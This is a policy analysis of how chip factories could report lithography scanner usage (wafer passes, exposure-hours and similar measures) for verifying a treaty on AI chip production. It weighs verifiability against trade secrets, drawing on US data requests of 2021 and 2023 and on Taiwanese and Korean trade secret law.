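# Privacy-preserving reporting of lithography scanner usage for treaty verification

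## What a scanner usage report is and what it has to prove

A scanner usage report is a regular declaration of how much work the lithography scanners in a chip factory have done. Scanners print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, one layer at a time, and no factory can make advanced chips without them. If states agreed by treaty to limit or track the production of such chips, they could ask each factory for figures on its scanners, such as the number of wafers printed or the hours of exposure, and send inspectors to check them. But the logs behind those figures also record how the factory makes its chips, which its owner guards closely.

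No treaty currently requires scanner usage reports. The idea comes from research on international limits on AI, whose developers depend on advanced chips. Most of the practical experience comes from uranium enrichment plants, nuclear warhead accounting, industrial statistics, and disputes over chip companies' data. Some of that experience applies to chip factories better than the rest.

### What the machine does

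A chip begins as a small rectangle on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many copies of one design. The factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and loads it into the scanner. The scanner uses light to copy the pattern of a single layer from a master plate (the mask) onto the resist, one patch at a time, until the pattern covers the wafer. Other machines then develop the resist, etch the pattern into the material beneath and add new material, and the wafer returns to a scanner for its next layer.

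A wafer pass is one trip of a wafer through a scanner. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, some of which need more than one pass, so a finished wafer needs many passes. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produces seven-nanometre chips on older scanners by multi-patterning, which means printing several patterns in turn on the same wafer. Multi-patterning costs more and spoils more chips. It also means two factories with the same number of passes can produce quite different numbers of finished wafers.

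Three terms from the factory floor matter for what follows. Dose is the light energy that the scanner delivers per unit of wafer area. Engineers tune it to the resist and the pattern, and a higher dose generally means a longer exposure, so timing records carry some information about it. Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lines up with those beneath it. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and it suffers when dose or overlay drifts. Factories arrive at good settings through long trial and error, which is why a competitor would like to see them. (Wafers travel in lots, usually of 25, and the logs usually follow the lot.)

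### Why treaty designers look at lithography

Scanner reporting is attractive because there are few places to monitor. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, generated by firing a laser at droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second. The Dutch company ASML makes all of them, and Gilli and colleagues put the price at around $180 million each, or $380 million for the newest type. There are also few buyers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips that go into AI hardware. Most AI chips come from TSMC's five-nanometre family of processes, which probably only two or three plants support.

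Older equipment is the first of two complications. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, lead a group of Chinese firms that are buying older scanners, which use deep ultraviolet light, and repurposing them. A treaty that covered only EUV machines would miss this production, but adding the older machines would bring in many more factories, most of which make chips of no interest to inspectors.

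The other complication is that output per machine changes over time. Samsung, TSMC and Intel have agreed on a technical change that could raise chip production on ASML's newest scanners by 40 percent, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). With such improvements, the same limit on the number of scanners would allow more chip production. This is one argument for measuring how much scanners are used as well as counting them.

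### What the proposals ask of a chip factory

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to confirm that a factory makes no more than a set number of chips, or makes only authorised designs. It also lists factory shutdowns that outsiders can confirm from satellite images and electricity use. A scanner report is most directly useful for checking the number of chips. It reveals little about designs, because the same scanner can print both phone processors and AI processors.

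*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) suggests an early version of the idea, in which inspectors count the lithography machines in a factory, or measure its floor area, to estimate the maximum number of chips it could produce. It also proposes limiting inspectors' access where trade secrets are at stake. The estimate is crude, but scanners are hard to hide from inspectors on site. A usage report would refine it, because a factory that runs its scanners at half capacity could then get credit for doing so.

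Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, offer a longer list of measures. Chip factories and other key suppliers would enter their plants in a central registry. Firms would document each transfer of components along the supply chain. Intelligence agencies and an international body would track inputs from raw materials to EUV machines. Inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits would check that a plant has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. They think such inspections could start within a year. They mention many possible ways to track production in practice and leave the details to future work.

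The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the closest thing to treaty text. Article II lists lithography among the chip manufacturing equipment it covers. Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor AI chip production from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, and states would halt production at any plant where monitoring was not feasible. An executive council (initially just the United States and China) could cap total annual production of AI chips. Selling manufacturing equipment, even between parties, would need the council's consensus. The monitoring methods would go into an annex that nobody has written yet.

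That gap stands out because the same draft lists the fields states would report for finished chips but has no equivalent list for production. Within 120 days of entry into force, each state would submit a register of its large chip clusters with location, type, quantity, interconnections and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals, including the three just described. Six of the eight include some form of production tracking, three include factory inspections and two include production caps. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking feasible for now, because so few plants can make the chips and states could halt production altogether in the worst case. But they assume that each state carries out its controls properly, and they do not model how the United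 States and China would check each other, which is most of the problem for a scanner report.

None of these four works specifies a format for scanner data, so a designer has to decide mostly from scratch what quantity to report, over what period, in how much detail and how to check it.

### Who wants to know what

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the party that tries to demonstrate its compliance the Prover and the party that examines the evidence the Verifier. A state can be both at once. Chip factories complicate this scheme because the treaty binds the host state, but the records belong to a company, and some of the secrets in them belong to its customers or suppliers.

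| Party | Wants to learn | Wants to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Whether competitors face the same limits; how busy they are | Process settings, yield, spare capacity, customer mix |
| Foundry's customers | Whether the foundry protects their orders; rivals' volumes | Designs, order sizes, launch dates |
| Scanner maker | How its machines perform in use | Machine design, performance limits, service methods |
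| Host state | Whether other states comply | Military production, weak points in its industry |
| Rival states | True output; anything useful to their own chip industry | How much their intelligence services already know |
| Inspectorate | Whether declarations hold up | Which sites and records it will check next |

These interests have come up in arms control before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that negotiators of nuclear verification had to protect commercial as well as state secrets and keep national industries competitive. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a foundry also serves competing customers on the same machines, so a figure that is harmless to the foundry may still expose a customer.

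ASML, the scanner maker, is neither Prover nor Verifier, but it knows a great deal about its machines. Gilli and colleagues report that it keeps roughly 10,000 support engineers inside its customers' factories, working day and night shifts. According to ASML (2026), its systems generate terabytes of data, and it uses error logs and service records to diagnose faults. The technology site Silicon Canals cites reports that ASML can detect remotely when an EUV machine loses its connection, and that customers cannot move one without the company's involvement. If those second-hand reports are right, a partial record of scanner activity already exists outside the foundry's sole control. ASML isn't an ideal witness, though, because its business depends on its customers' confidence, and Beijing might well doubt the neutrality of a Dutch company that has to obey Western export controls.

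Taiwan is a difficult case as a host state because the leading foundry is there and Taiwan's diplomatic position makes ordinary treaty membership awkward. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent a three-way agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under it, Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors even though it does not belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

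### Transparency against security

The underlying conflict is what Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call the transparency–security trade-off. A deal has to reveal enough for one side to catch the other cheating, but the same information may help the first side win a later conflict. In their model, a state that opens itself to monitoring raises the chance of detection from $\tau_c$ (closed) to $\tau_o$ (open), but may also lower what it can expect from a conflict, from $W_c$ to $W_o$. A workable deal needs a degree of openness at which detection is likely enough and the loss $W_c - W_o$ is small enough. Sometimes no such degree exists, and no deal is possible even though both sides would gain from one.

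Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence includes the naval talks between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the construction of capital ships, which states could verify through espionage, without inspectors. Scanners fall between these two cases, because satellites can find a building as large as a chip factory but cannot count wafer passes. Coe and Vaynman also warn that even voluntary reports can let readers infer things the reporting state never meant to disclose.

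Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, examines when technology eases the trade-off. She argues that no technology can remove the part that arises when the fact that proves compliance is itself the secret, as with a list of military bases, which is also a list of targets. The rest comes from extra information that monitors pick up along the way, which better design can reduce. Her remedy, which she calls demonstrable control, requires that the parties can set how much a monitoring tool collects and that the monitored side can confirm it collects no more than that. A promise of discretion is not enough, since American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component and both sides knew it.

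A treaty on production volume does not need dose and overlay settings, so a good design could leave them out of the scanner data it reports. Production volume is commercially sensitive too, but the treaty cannot be verified without it, so the parties can make the figure less precise or delay its release but cannot withhold it entirely.

Coe and Vaynman's theory needs some adjustment to fit a factory, because it treats the harm from openness as a loss of military advantage for the state itself. Much of the harm from a scanner report would fall on a company, as lost business, and foundries have resisted governments' requests for such data before. A government might accept that loss more readily than a military risk, but it might not if it regards its leading foundry as a strategic asset.

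Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the trade-off to the monitoring of AI training and argues that a series of aggregate reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially to a reader who combines them with satellite images, hiring data and power consumption. The reader can also store the reports and learn more from them years later with better tools. Daley therefore proposes "filterability" as a design requirement, meaning that the parties should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to audit what the monitors collected and kept. Daley says it is still conjecture whether any scheme can achieve this against a determined state.

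### One scanner and four tests

In an invented example, one scanner performs 100,000 wafer passes in a month, in 4,000 lots of 25 wafers. Its light falls on wafers for a total of 300 hours, called its exposure-hours. That is about 42 percent of the 720 hours in a 30-day month. The scanner spends the rest moving and aligning wafers, undergoing maintenance or standing idle. At the end of the month the foundry makes a declaration about the scanner. The four tests of that declaration are whether it is correct, whether it is complete, what it leaks, and whether an outsider can check it.

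A report is correct if the declared figures match what the machine did. Suppose the foundry declares only 90,000 of its 100,000 passes, leaving out 10,000 passes, or 400 lots. If each finished wafer goes through this scanner 20 times, the gap conceals 500 finished wafers. Whether a verification scheme must catch a gap that size is partly a political choice. Daley recalls that in 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three, and that neither number came from a technical calculation. Governments would have to agree on a similar margin for wafer passes.

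A declaration can count every wafer correctly and still be incomplete if the foundry runs a second scanner it never declared or leaves some of the first one's operating hours out of the log. Experience with nuclear verification suggests that such omissions are more dangerous than errors in what is declared. Baker's review found no known major failures in the strongest systems, but the IAEA's earlier system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The chip industry already has a dispute of this kind. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it, and Gilli and colleagues noted that no supporting evidence had become public by late July. Accurate reports from every known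 factory would not settle the dispute.

Leakage is whatever a reader can infer beyond the fact the report was meant to establish. Suppose the foundry declares 100,000 passes and 300 exposure-hours. Dividing the hours by the passes gives an average exposure of 10.8 seconds per pass. A competitor with a good idea of the scanner's light output could then roughly estimate the average dose, which neither figure reveals alone. Repeated reports also leak information. If the monthly passes jump shortly before one customer launches a new product, a reader can guess whose wafers they were.

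The last test is whether someone who distrusts the foundry and its government can confirm the figures. An audit by the host state's own officials may be honest, but a rival state has little reason to rely on it. Inspectors could compare the declaration with a counter on the machine or with the maker's service records. Cryptographic methods could also help, including commitments, which fix a record without revealing it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about hidden data without revealing anything else. This test is hard to reconcile with protecting the foundry's secrets. Handing over the full log for all 4,000 lots would give an inspector plenty to check but leave the foundry few secrets. If the foundry declared only the figure of 100,000, it would reveal little, but an outsider with no other evidence would have to take its word.

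## Deciding what must stay secret

The designer of a scanner report has to decide, field by field, what the foundry may withhold. The designer can judge each field by asking what a rival company or a foreign government could do with it, how long it would stay useful to either, and whether a verifier needs it. The foundry knows its own secrets best, but letting it write the list of withheld fields alone would be a mistake, because it would have good reason to include everything, even the figures the treaty exists to collect.

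Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, offers a rough first filter. It protects business information that is not generally known or easily accessible to people who normally handle that kind of information, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, according to the text published by TIPO, Taiwan's intellectual property office.

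Some production data fail the first test because they are already public. In April 2026 TSMC told an industry audience that it expected its capacity for two-nanometre chips, its newest generation, to grow by 70 percent a year until 2028, the Taipei Times reported. It added that five plants would start volume production in 2026. TSMC could hardly claim to an inspector that those facts were secret. But the test also covers particular combinations of facts, so a log might still count as secret even if outsiders knew many of its entries.

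Chemical weapons inspections offer a precedent for listing what must stay secret, because they too take inspectors into private plants with process secrets. The American rules that implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), name the categories of confidential business information. These include pricing, research data and any "plant design, process, technology or operating method". They also include sales and marketing data, with an exception for shipment data, presumably because inspectors have to follow where chemicals go. A scanner treaty could similarly protect production data in general, with an exception for wafer passes.

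### What each field is worth, and for how long

Dose and overlay are the clearest candidates for secrecy. A rival that knew a foundry's dose for each layer could skip some of the trial and error needed to find it, and overlay results would show how well the foundry controls its hardest layers. This would help the rival only partly, because good settings also depend on the resist, the mask and the other machines in the plant.

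The closest evidence of what a recipient does with such data comes from a case about etching. A former TSMC engineer, Chen Li-ming, joined the Taiwanese arm of the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron and repeatedly asked former colleagues for technical information from 2023 to 2025. According to prosecutors, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), photographs of material about two-nanometre etching equipment were meant to help Tokyo Electron improve its machines and win more TSMC orders. The company that stood to gain was a supplier, so a list drawn up with only rival foundries in mind would overlook a likely reader of the data.

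How long process settings stay valuable depends on who reads them. A leading rival soon loses interest in old settings, but a chipmaker that is trying to catch up, such as SMIC, may want them a decade later. Taiwan's rules are consistent with both timescales. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*, a rule that the government expected to bring in by the end of 2025 would let TSMC take abroad only processes one generation older than its best. That suggests settings stay valuable for a few years, although TSMC building its own plant abroad is very different from publishing its settings. Taiwan's list of protected technologies, however, goes back to 14-nanometre chips, which the industry first mass-produced in the mid-2010s.

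If two foundries charge the same for a wafer, working chips cost the customer less from the one with the higher yield. A rival that knew a foundry's yield could use it in sales talks and to see how far ahead or behind it is. Governments would also want yield figures. SMIC's yield on seven-nanometre chips, for example, would help Washington judge how well its export controls work, and Beijing would probably prefer to hide it.

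Leaving yield out of the scanner report may not protect it. Suppose a plant finishes 20,000 wafers in a month, each with room for 60 large AI chips, or 1.2 million chips. If a separate register of finished chips, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, grows by 840,000 chips from that plant, the yield is about 70 percent. A single yield figure from the early months of a process goes out of date within perhaps a year, but a long series shows how fast the foundry improves its yield.

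Utilisation, the share of capacity in use, matters most in price negotiations. A customer who learns that a plant is running at half capacity will ask for a discount. The figure also shows a foreign government how much more another state could produce in a crisis. It is out of date within a quarter or two, but it is hard to keep out of a usage report. A reader who believes that the scanner in the earlier example has a capacity of 160,000 passes a month can divide the declared 100,000 by that and get 62.5 percent.

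If a customer's name is disclosed, a rival foundry can pursue the account, the customer's competitors can watch its orders, and a government could use the name to choose targets for sanctions. Secrecy loses much of its value once the product is on sale and specialists can take it apart, though the contract may require confidentiality for longer. The secret belongs partly to the customer, so the foundry can't decide alone to disclose it.

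The last field is the production ramp, the rise in output as a new plant or process comes into service. Rivals could use advance knowledge of the ramp to time their own investments and price cuts, and governments would get early notice of another state's future supply. This information loses most of its value when the plant reaches full volume. Companies announce parts of the ramp, as TSMC did, but usually without monthly figures.

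These lifetimes are rough judgements that foundry engineers would need to correct. Two disputes over chip data give some indication of whether the ranking is right.

### The American data request of 2021

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies throughout the supply chain to fill in a questionnaire by 8 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) had 13 questions for producers and their suppliers and another 13 for companies that buy chips. The department asked producers to break down their sales by chip type and process generation. For the products with the longest backlog of orders, it also asked for the past month's sales, the place of manufacture, and the top three customers and each one's share. Other questions covered delivery times, stocks, spare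 capacity and expansion plans.

The department did not ask for yield, dose or overlay, so the dispute that followed was about commercial data. Companies could mark pages as confidential if they cited a legal basis and supplied a second version for the public. The request was voluntary, but The Japan Times reported that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had warned that the White House might use the Defense Production Act or other tools on companies that did not respond.

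South Korea's industry minister raised the matter in Washington. Lee and Yang (2021), in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data*, quoted an unnamed source who feared that a leak would "make it really easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another". A source also told them that memory makers had more to lose than foundries from leaks about stocks and prices, because one memory design goes into many devices. This complicates any single ranking, since a memory maker could rank a field near the top that a foundry would rank in the middle. An analyst they interviewed saw geopolitical risk in giving Washington the names of Chinese customers.

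Some people in Taiwan also feared that the US government wanted trade secrets, and some in China worried that it would use TSMC's answers to sanction Chinese companies. Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, declined to intervene. According to the Taipei Times, she told reporters that it would not be appropriate for her ministry to know what the companies had submitted, but that she trusted them to protect their customers' data. A host state under a treaty could not stay uninvolved, because it would be responsible for the declaration.

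The companies eventually answered but withheld some information. TSMC gave no customer-specific data. Samsung did not name its customers because its contracts barred it from doing so, according to The Nation's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021), and both Samsung and SK hynix kept sensitive details of sales and inventories to a minimum. The Israeli foundry Tower Semiconductor withheld its backlog, product attributes and monthly sales, citing non-disclosure agreements. The Taiwanese packaging company ASE left most of its public form blank but attached a data sheet that the public could not open, so a blank column did not always mean that the department received nothing.

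Washington seems to have made concessions too. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021) describes a reported compromise that let companies group their figures into categories such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile" instead of listing customers. Samsung asked the department to keep its whole submission confidential, while SK Hynix filed both public and confidential data.

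The U.S. Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses to its request for information on the semiconductor supply chain, and it could still publish useful findings. *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reported that median demand rose by up to 17 percent between 2019 and 2021, and that buyers' median stocks of the scarcest chips fell from 40 days' supply to fewer than five. It also named the chip types in shortest supply, such as microcontrollers made on 40- to 250-nanometre processes, and identified wafer production capacity as the main bottleneck. The figure closest to a scanner report was that factories were running at over 90 percent of capacity. That figure came from the Semiconductor Industry Association, although remarks by the department listed a similar one among the findings of the request.

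Medians and product categories were enough for the department because it wanted to understand a market, and government statistics programmes work in a similar way. A verifier has to know what each plant did, and a median over 150 companies would hide the one that cheated. Some replies fell short even for the department's purpose, and Shepardson (2022) reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices* that Raimondo promised to go "company by company" for the rest. The department also shared its findings with foreign governments, and a foundry would remember that if someone later promised to keep its data in one place.

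The episode supports ranking customer identity high among the things to keep secret, because the companies defended it most consistently. It also suggests that firms that refuse to name customers will accept reporting in coarser categories. It doesn't show how they would defend dose or overlay data.

### The subsidy applications of 2023

Yield came up two years later, when the Commerce Department invited applications under the CHIPS Act, a $52 billion programme of subsidies for chip research and manufacturing. KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix asked to swallow tough pill over US CHIPS Act* (March 2023) listed wafer numbers, operating rates, yields and prices among the data applicants had to submit, along with materials such as silicon and nitrogen. An executive at a Korean chipmaker called some of the requirements "hardly acceptable".

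The forms were less rigid than that. The programme's office is part of NIST, the US standards agency, whose *Pre-Application Financial Model White Paper* (2023) described an optional spreadsheet for an optional first stage. The spreadsheet had cells for monthly wafers at full capacity, the price per wafer, and the ramp-up in production. In NIST's invented example, output rose from 80,000 wafers in the first year of production to 240,000 two years later. Yield and utilisation appeared only as topics an applicant might discuss in the accompanying text.

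Although the critics were wrong about the first form, they were largely right about the full application, which involved more detail. NIST's *Guiding Principles for Full Application Financial Model* (2023) showed capacity, utilisation, yield and price separately for each type of wafer, and suggested that applicants might also split the figures by customer. Forecasts would be quarterly until the plant broke even and annual after that. The guide was not binding, but it warned that too little detail could lead to further questions and delay.

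The chipmakers worried about how much the fields would reveal together. In *S.Korea, Taiwan chipmakers express concern about US subsidy criteria*, Lee and Blanchard (2023) quote a Korean industry source as saying that cost structure mattered most and that experts could read a company's strategy from the data "at a glance". South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, raised the issue with the US trade representative. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told reporters that some of the subsidy conditions "cannot be accepted". In May the Korean chip industry's association asked Washington to limit the sensitive material it demanded and to sign non-disclosure agreements with applicants, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Submits Opinions on Semiconductor Act to US*.

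The US government responded mostly by promising better protection. NIST's *Handling of Confidential Information*, a web page from the same month, cites a law that makes federal employees criminally liable for leaking trade secrets. It also cites a CHIPS Act exemption from freedom-of-information requests. Contractors working on the applications had to sign non-disclosure agreements. But the page also says that the office may pass applicants' data to other parts of the government, including the defence department and the director of national intelligence. The pre-application model was still optional in the August 2023 version, NIST's *CHIPS Incentive Program*, and a later NIST funding template still had fields for utilisation and yield.

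TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix went on to accept awards in late 2024. This suggests chipmakers will share forecasts of yield and utilisation with a government under some conditions, though what each company disclosed is confidential. The conditions were unusually good, because a friendly government was offering billions of dollars and could prosecute its own staff for a leak. A treaty inspectorate would probably pay nothing, and it might employ citizens of rival states. The applications also contained forecasts for new plants, which were less revealing than an existing plant's operating records.

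### What the law already forbids

A foundry might break the law by cooperating with inspectors. Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to protect trade secrets in what it calls national core key technologies. Lee and Li's *Announcement of National Core Key Technologies* translates the relevant article, which forbids anyone to disclose such secrets "without authorization or beyond the scope of authorization" for a foreign country or for an organisation that a foreign country has set up or substantially controls. A court could plausibly treat an international inspectorate as such an organisation.

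The list of technologies grew from 22 items in December 2023 to 32 a year later, according to Lee and Li's *Executive Yuan Publishes Amendment to the List of National Core Key Technologies*. It reached 42 in November 2025, according to Chuang and Chan's *Taiwan expands list of core national technologies to strengthen trade secret protection*. One item covers manufacturing technology for chips of 14 nanometres and below, along with the key gases, chemicals and equipment. That item probably includes a dose recipe for an advanced layer but not a monthly count of wafer passes, though a cautious company lawyer would want written confirmation that the count is excluded.

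Economic espionage involving these technologies carries 5 to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million, or more if the offender's profit exceeds that amount. Using the secrets abroad carries 3 to 10 years. The 2022 changes also made attempts punishable and exposed employers to fines for what their staff do, according to Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act*.

The Tokyo Electron case, the first against a company under these provisions, shows that the courts use them. On 27 April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to 10 years in prison and another former TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, to six. Two more engineers received three and two years. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reported that the Supreme Court dismissed both Chens' appeals on 30 July. Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese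 arm received a suspended sentence and has to pay TSMC NT$100 million (about $3 million) and the treasury NT$50 million. An employee of the Taiwanese arm is still appealing a suspended sentence for destroying evidence. The secrets concerned two-nanometre and 14-nanometre processes, and Tokyo Electron had found no evidence that the two-nanometre technology reached third parties.

This was covert copying for commercial gain, and an engineer who gave a log to an official inspector would be in a very different position. But without clear authorisation for the disclosure, the same statute would apply, and few engineers would want to risk prosecution when courts have imposed ten-year sentences.

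South Korea has similar rules. Its industrial technology law restricts technologies whose leakage abroad could harm national security and the economy, according to asialaw. A minister designates these technologies after an expert committee deliberates, according to Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm. Amendments that took effect in July 2025 raised the maximum fine for leaking them abroad from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won. The amendments also made knowledge, rather than intent, enough for criminal liability, according to *South Korea Moves to Strengthen Protection of National Core Technologies* (2025). An employee who knew that data would go abroad might therefore find it harder to plead that they meant no harm. The authorities can now also require a company to obtain an official determination of whether it holds such technology, as Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and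 Protection of Industrial Technology* describes.

TRIPS is a weaker constraint. It obliges states to let companies stop others from acquiring or disclosing their secrets in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices", which a footnote defines to include breach of contract and breach of confidence. A report required by national law is probably compatible with that, but a leak from the inspectorate to a competitor would not be. A foundry that volunteered its customers' names could break customer contracts like Samsung's, though one acting under a legal order would usually have a defence.

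### Whether inspectors need an exemption

A treaty would almost certainly need an express exemption in Taiwanese and South Korean law, at least for what inspectors see on site. The exemption could be narrow if the regular declaration contained only wafer passes and scanner identities, because the law could authorise those fields by name and leave the ban on everything else intact. Plant staff would need the protection as much as the inspectors, who might have diplomatic immunity anyway.

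American law on chemical weapons inspections has the main parts of such an exemption. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the government will pass confidential business information to the convention's inspectorate in line with the treaty. The U.S. Code exempts the same information from public disclosure requests. Another part of the U.S. Code punishes leaks with sanctions of at least ten years on inspectorate staff whose actions have made the United States legally liable, and on foreign companies that knowingly helped them disclose American business secrets.

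In civil trade secret cases, a Taiwanese court can already appoint a neutral technical expert, called a verifier, to enter a company's premises and examine its documents (Chang, *Taiwan's recent developments in trade secret protection*). The company can ask the court to restrict who sees the verifier's report. A treaty could borrow this procedure, but its inspectors, unlike the verifier, would not answer to a Taiwanese judge. Taiwan may also be unable to join the treaty, so it might have to establish its exemption through domestic law or a side agreement.

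The fields inspectors need determine how wide the exemption must be. In the ranking below, utilisation and the ramp are the hardest to settle because a verifier needs much of the same information that a rival would want.

| Data field | Sensitivity | How long it stays sensitive | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner identity and location | Low | Years, but suppliers already know it | High: defines what the declaration covers |
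| Wafer passes | Medium | Months | High: the basic measure of output |
| Exposure-hours | Medium alone, high beside wafer passes because of what they imply about dose | As long as dose | Medium: a cross-check on passes |
| Utilisation | Medium | One or two quarters | High, but passes largely imply it |
| Production ramp | High until announced | Until the plant reaches full volume | Medium: early warning that output is nearing a limit |
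| Customer identity | High | Until the product is on sale, or longer by contract | Low for a limit on volume, high for a limit on who may buy |
| Yield | High | About a year for one figure, longer for a series | Medium: converts wafers into working chips |
| Overlay | Very high | A few years for a leading rival, a decade or more for one catching up | Very low |
| Dose | Very high | Same as overlay | Low: could help to test exposure-hours |

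## Choosing which quantity to report

A treaty could require a factory to report wafers started, wafers completed, wafer passes, exposure-hours, powered-on hours, or only whether it stayed within a limit. Each reveals something different about production, and some that seem harmless alone can expose a process setting when combined.

### Counting wafers

A count of wafers started measures how much a factory intended to make, but not how many wafers survived processing. Scanners don't record this count, so inspectors would have to check it against other evidence, perhaps purchases of blank silicon. Reporting it also gives rivals early warning of a production ramp, because a wafer spends weeks or months in the factory before it is finished.

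The number of wafers completed is closer to what a production treaty regulates. But a factory could take some wafers off the line a few layers early and finish them at another site, and its count of completed wafers would still be correct. The count also reveals the factory's yield to anyone who can compare it with a register of finished chips.

Wafer passes have the advantage that each one happens on a machine that inspectors can visit. The industry already uses the unit. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives energy use per wafer pass, which has fallen by 57 percent since 2018. It also discloses that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on its newest type of EUV scanner by the end of the year. Factories probably have the raw data too, since SEMI's *Line Item Revision to E90-1224, Specification for Substrate Tracking* describes an industry standard for following each wafer through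 a machine as widely adopted. (SEMI is the chip equipment industry's association.)

It is hard to convert a number of passes into a number of finished wafers. The American Enterprise Institute attempted the conversion for the roughly 90 advanced deep ultraviolet scanners that it thinks Chinese firms acquired in 2024. It assumed that each machine could make at most 2.4 million passes a year, or 275 an hour without a break, though it also says these machines can reach 330 an hour, which would raise the maximum to 2.9 million. A seven-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and on these scanners the factory has to print about a dozen of the layers two to four times. That comes to between 92 and 116 passes per wafer, so at 2.4 million passes each, the 90 machines could make about two million wafers a year. The institute's estimate is "several million", which could be right if other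 machines print the easier layers. An inspector who knew only the number of passes would be just as uncertain about the number of wafers.

### Counting time

Exposure-hours are a second measure of activity, and a factory that wanted to lie would have to falsify both measures consistently. However, exposure-hours are a poor measure of output. Graphien, an anonymous industry veteran, explains in *Litho World & Commerce* that a factory can slow its scanners and add alignment measurements to improve overlay, so machine time can rise while output stays the same.

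Better technology has the opposite effect. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, ASML has raised the power of a research light source from 600 to 1,000 watts and expects the technology to be ready for mass production by 2030. At the same dose, and if nothing else slowed the machine, each exposure would take 40 percent less time. The 300 exposure-hours that cover 100,000 passes in the running example would then cover about 167,000. A production cap written in exposure-hours would therefore allow two-thirds more passes.

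Deep ultraviolet scanners use lasers that fire in pulses, so a factory could report a pulse count instead. Sun, in *Standard for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM)*, noted in 2021 that SEMI had added pulse counts for these lasers to its standard on equipment performance. Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse LaserLife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources* describes a commercial precedent for metering them, a service contract from Cymer, which makes light sources for scanners. The contract's running costs scaled with wafer production, and Cymer monitored the lasers remotely around the clock. Chipmakers accepted this from a supplier they had chosen, but they might object if an inspector did the metering. Pulse counts carry the same risk as exposure-hours, because multiplying the pulses per pass by the energy of a pulse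 gives an estimate of the dose.

Powered-on hours are easy to understand, and inspectors could compare them with electricity records. But a scanner also draws power while it waits for wafers or undergoes repair. In 2019, AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* put the average uptime of EUV machines at about 75 percent, so a machine powered on all month could have been unavailable for production for about a quarter of that time. Reporting powered-on hours would reveal little sensitive information, but unless the total is zero, it would also be weak evidence of how much the scanner was used.

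### A yes or no

A factory could declare only that it stayed below a limit. This reveals the least, but an outsider can't verify it without underlying records to check. It also reveals more if the limit keeps changing. Suppose inspectors know that a scanner can perform up to 160,000 passes a month, and they choose each new limit to halve the remaining range. If the total held steady, five answers would narrow it to a range of 5,000 passes. The treaty should therefore fix the limits in advance and not let the inspectorate choose new ones.

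### How two harmless totals reveal the dose

The main trap is releasing wafer passes and exposure-hours together. In the running example, the two totals imply 10.8 seconds of light per pass. The average dose is then roughly

$$D \approx \frac{P\,t}{n\,A}$$

where $P$ is the power of the light at the wafer, $t$ is the exposure time per pass, $n$ is the number of fields (the patches that the scanner prints one at a time) and $A$ is the area of one field. If $P$ is 2.3 watts, each wafer receives 24.8 joules. Spread over 96 fields of 8.58 square centimetres, or 824 square centimetres in all, that makes about 30 millijoules per square centimetre.

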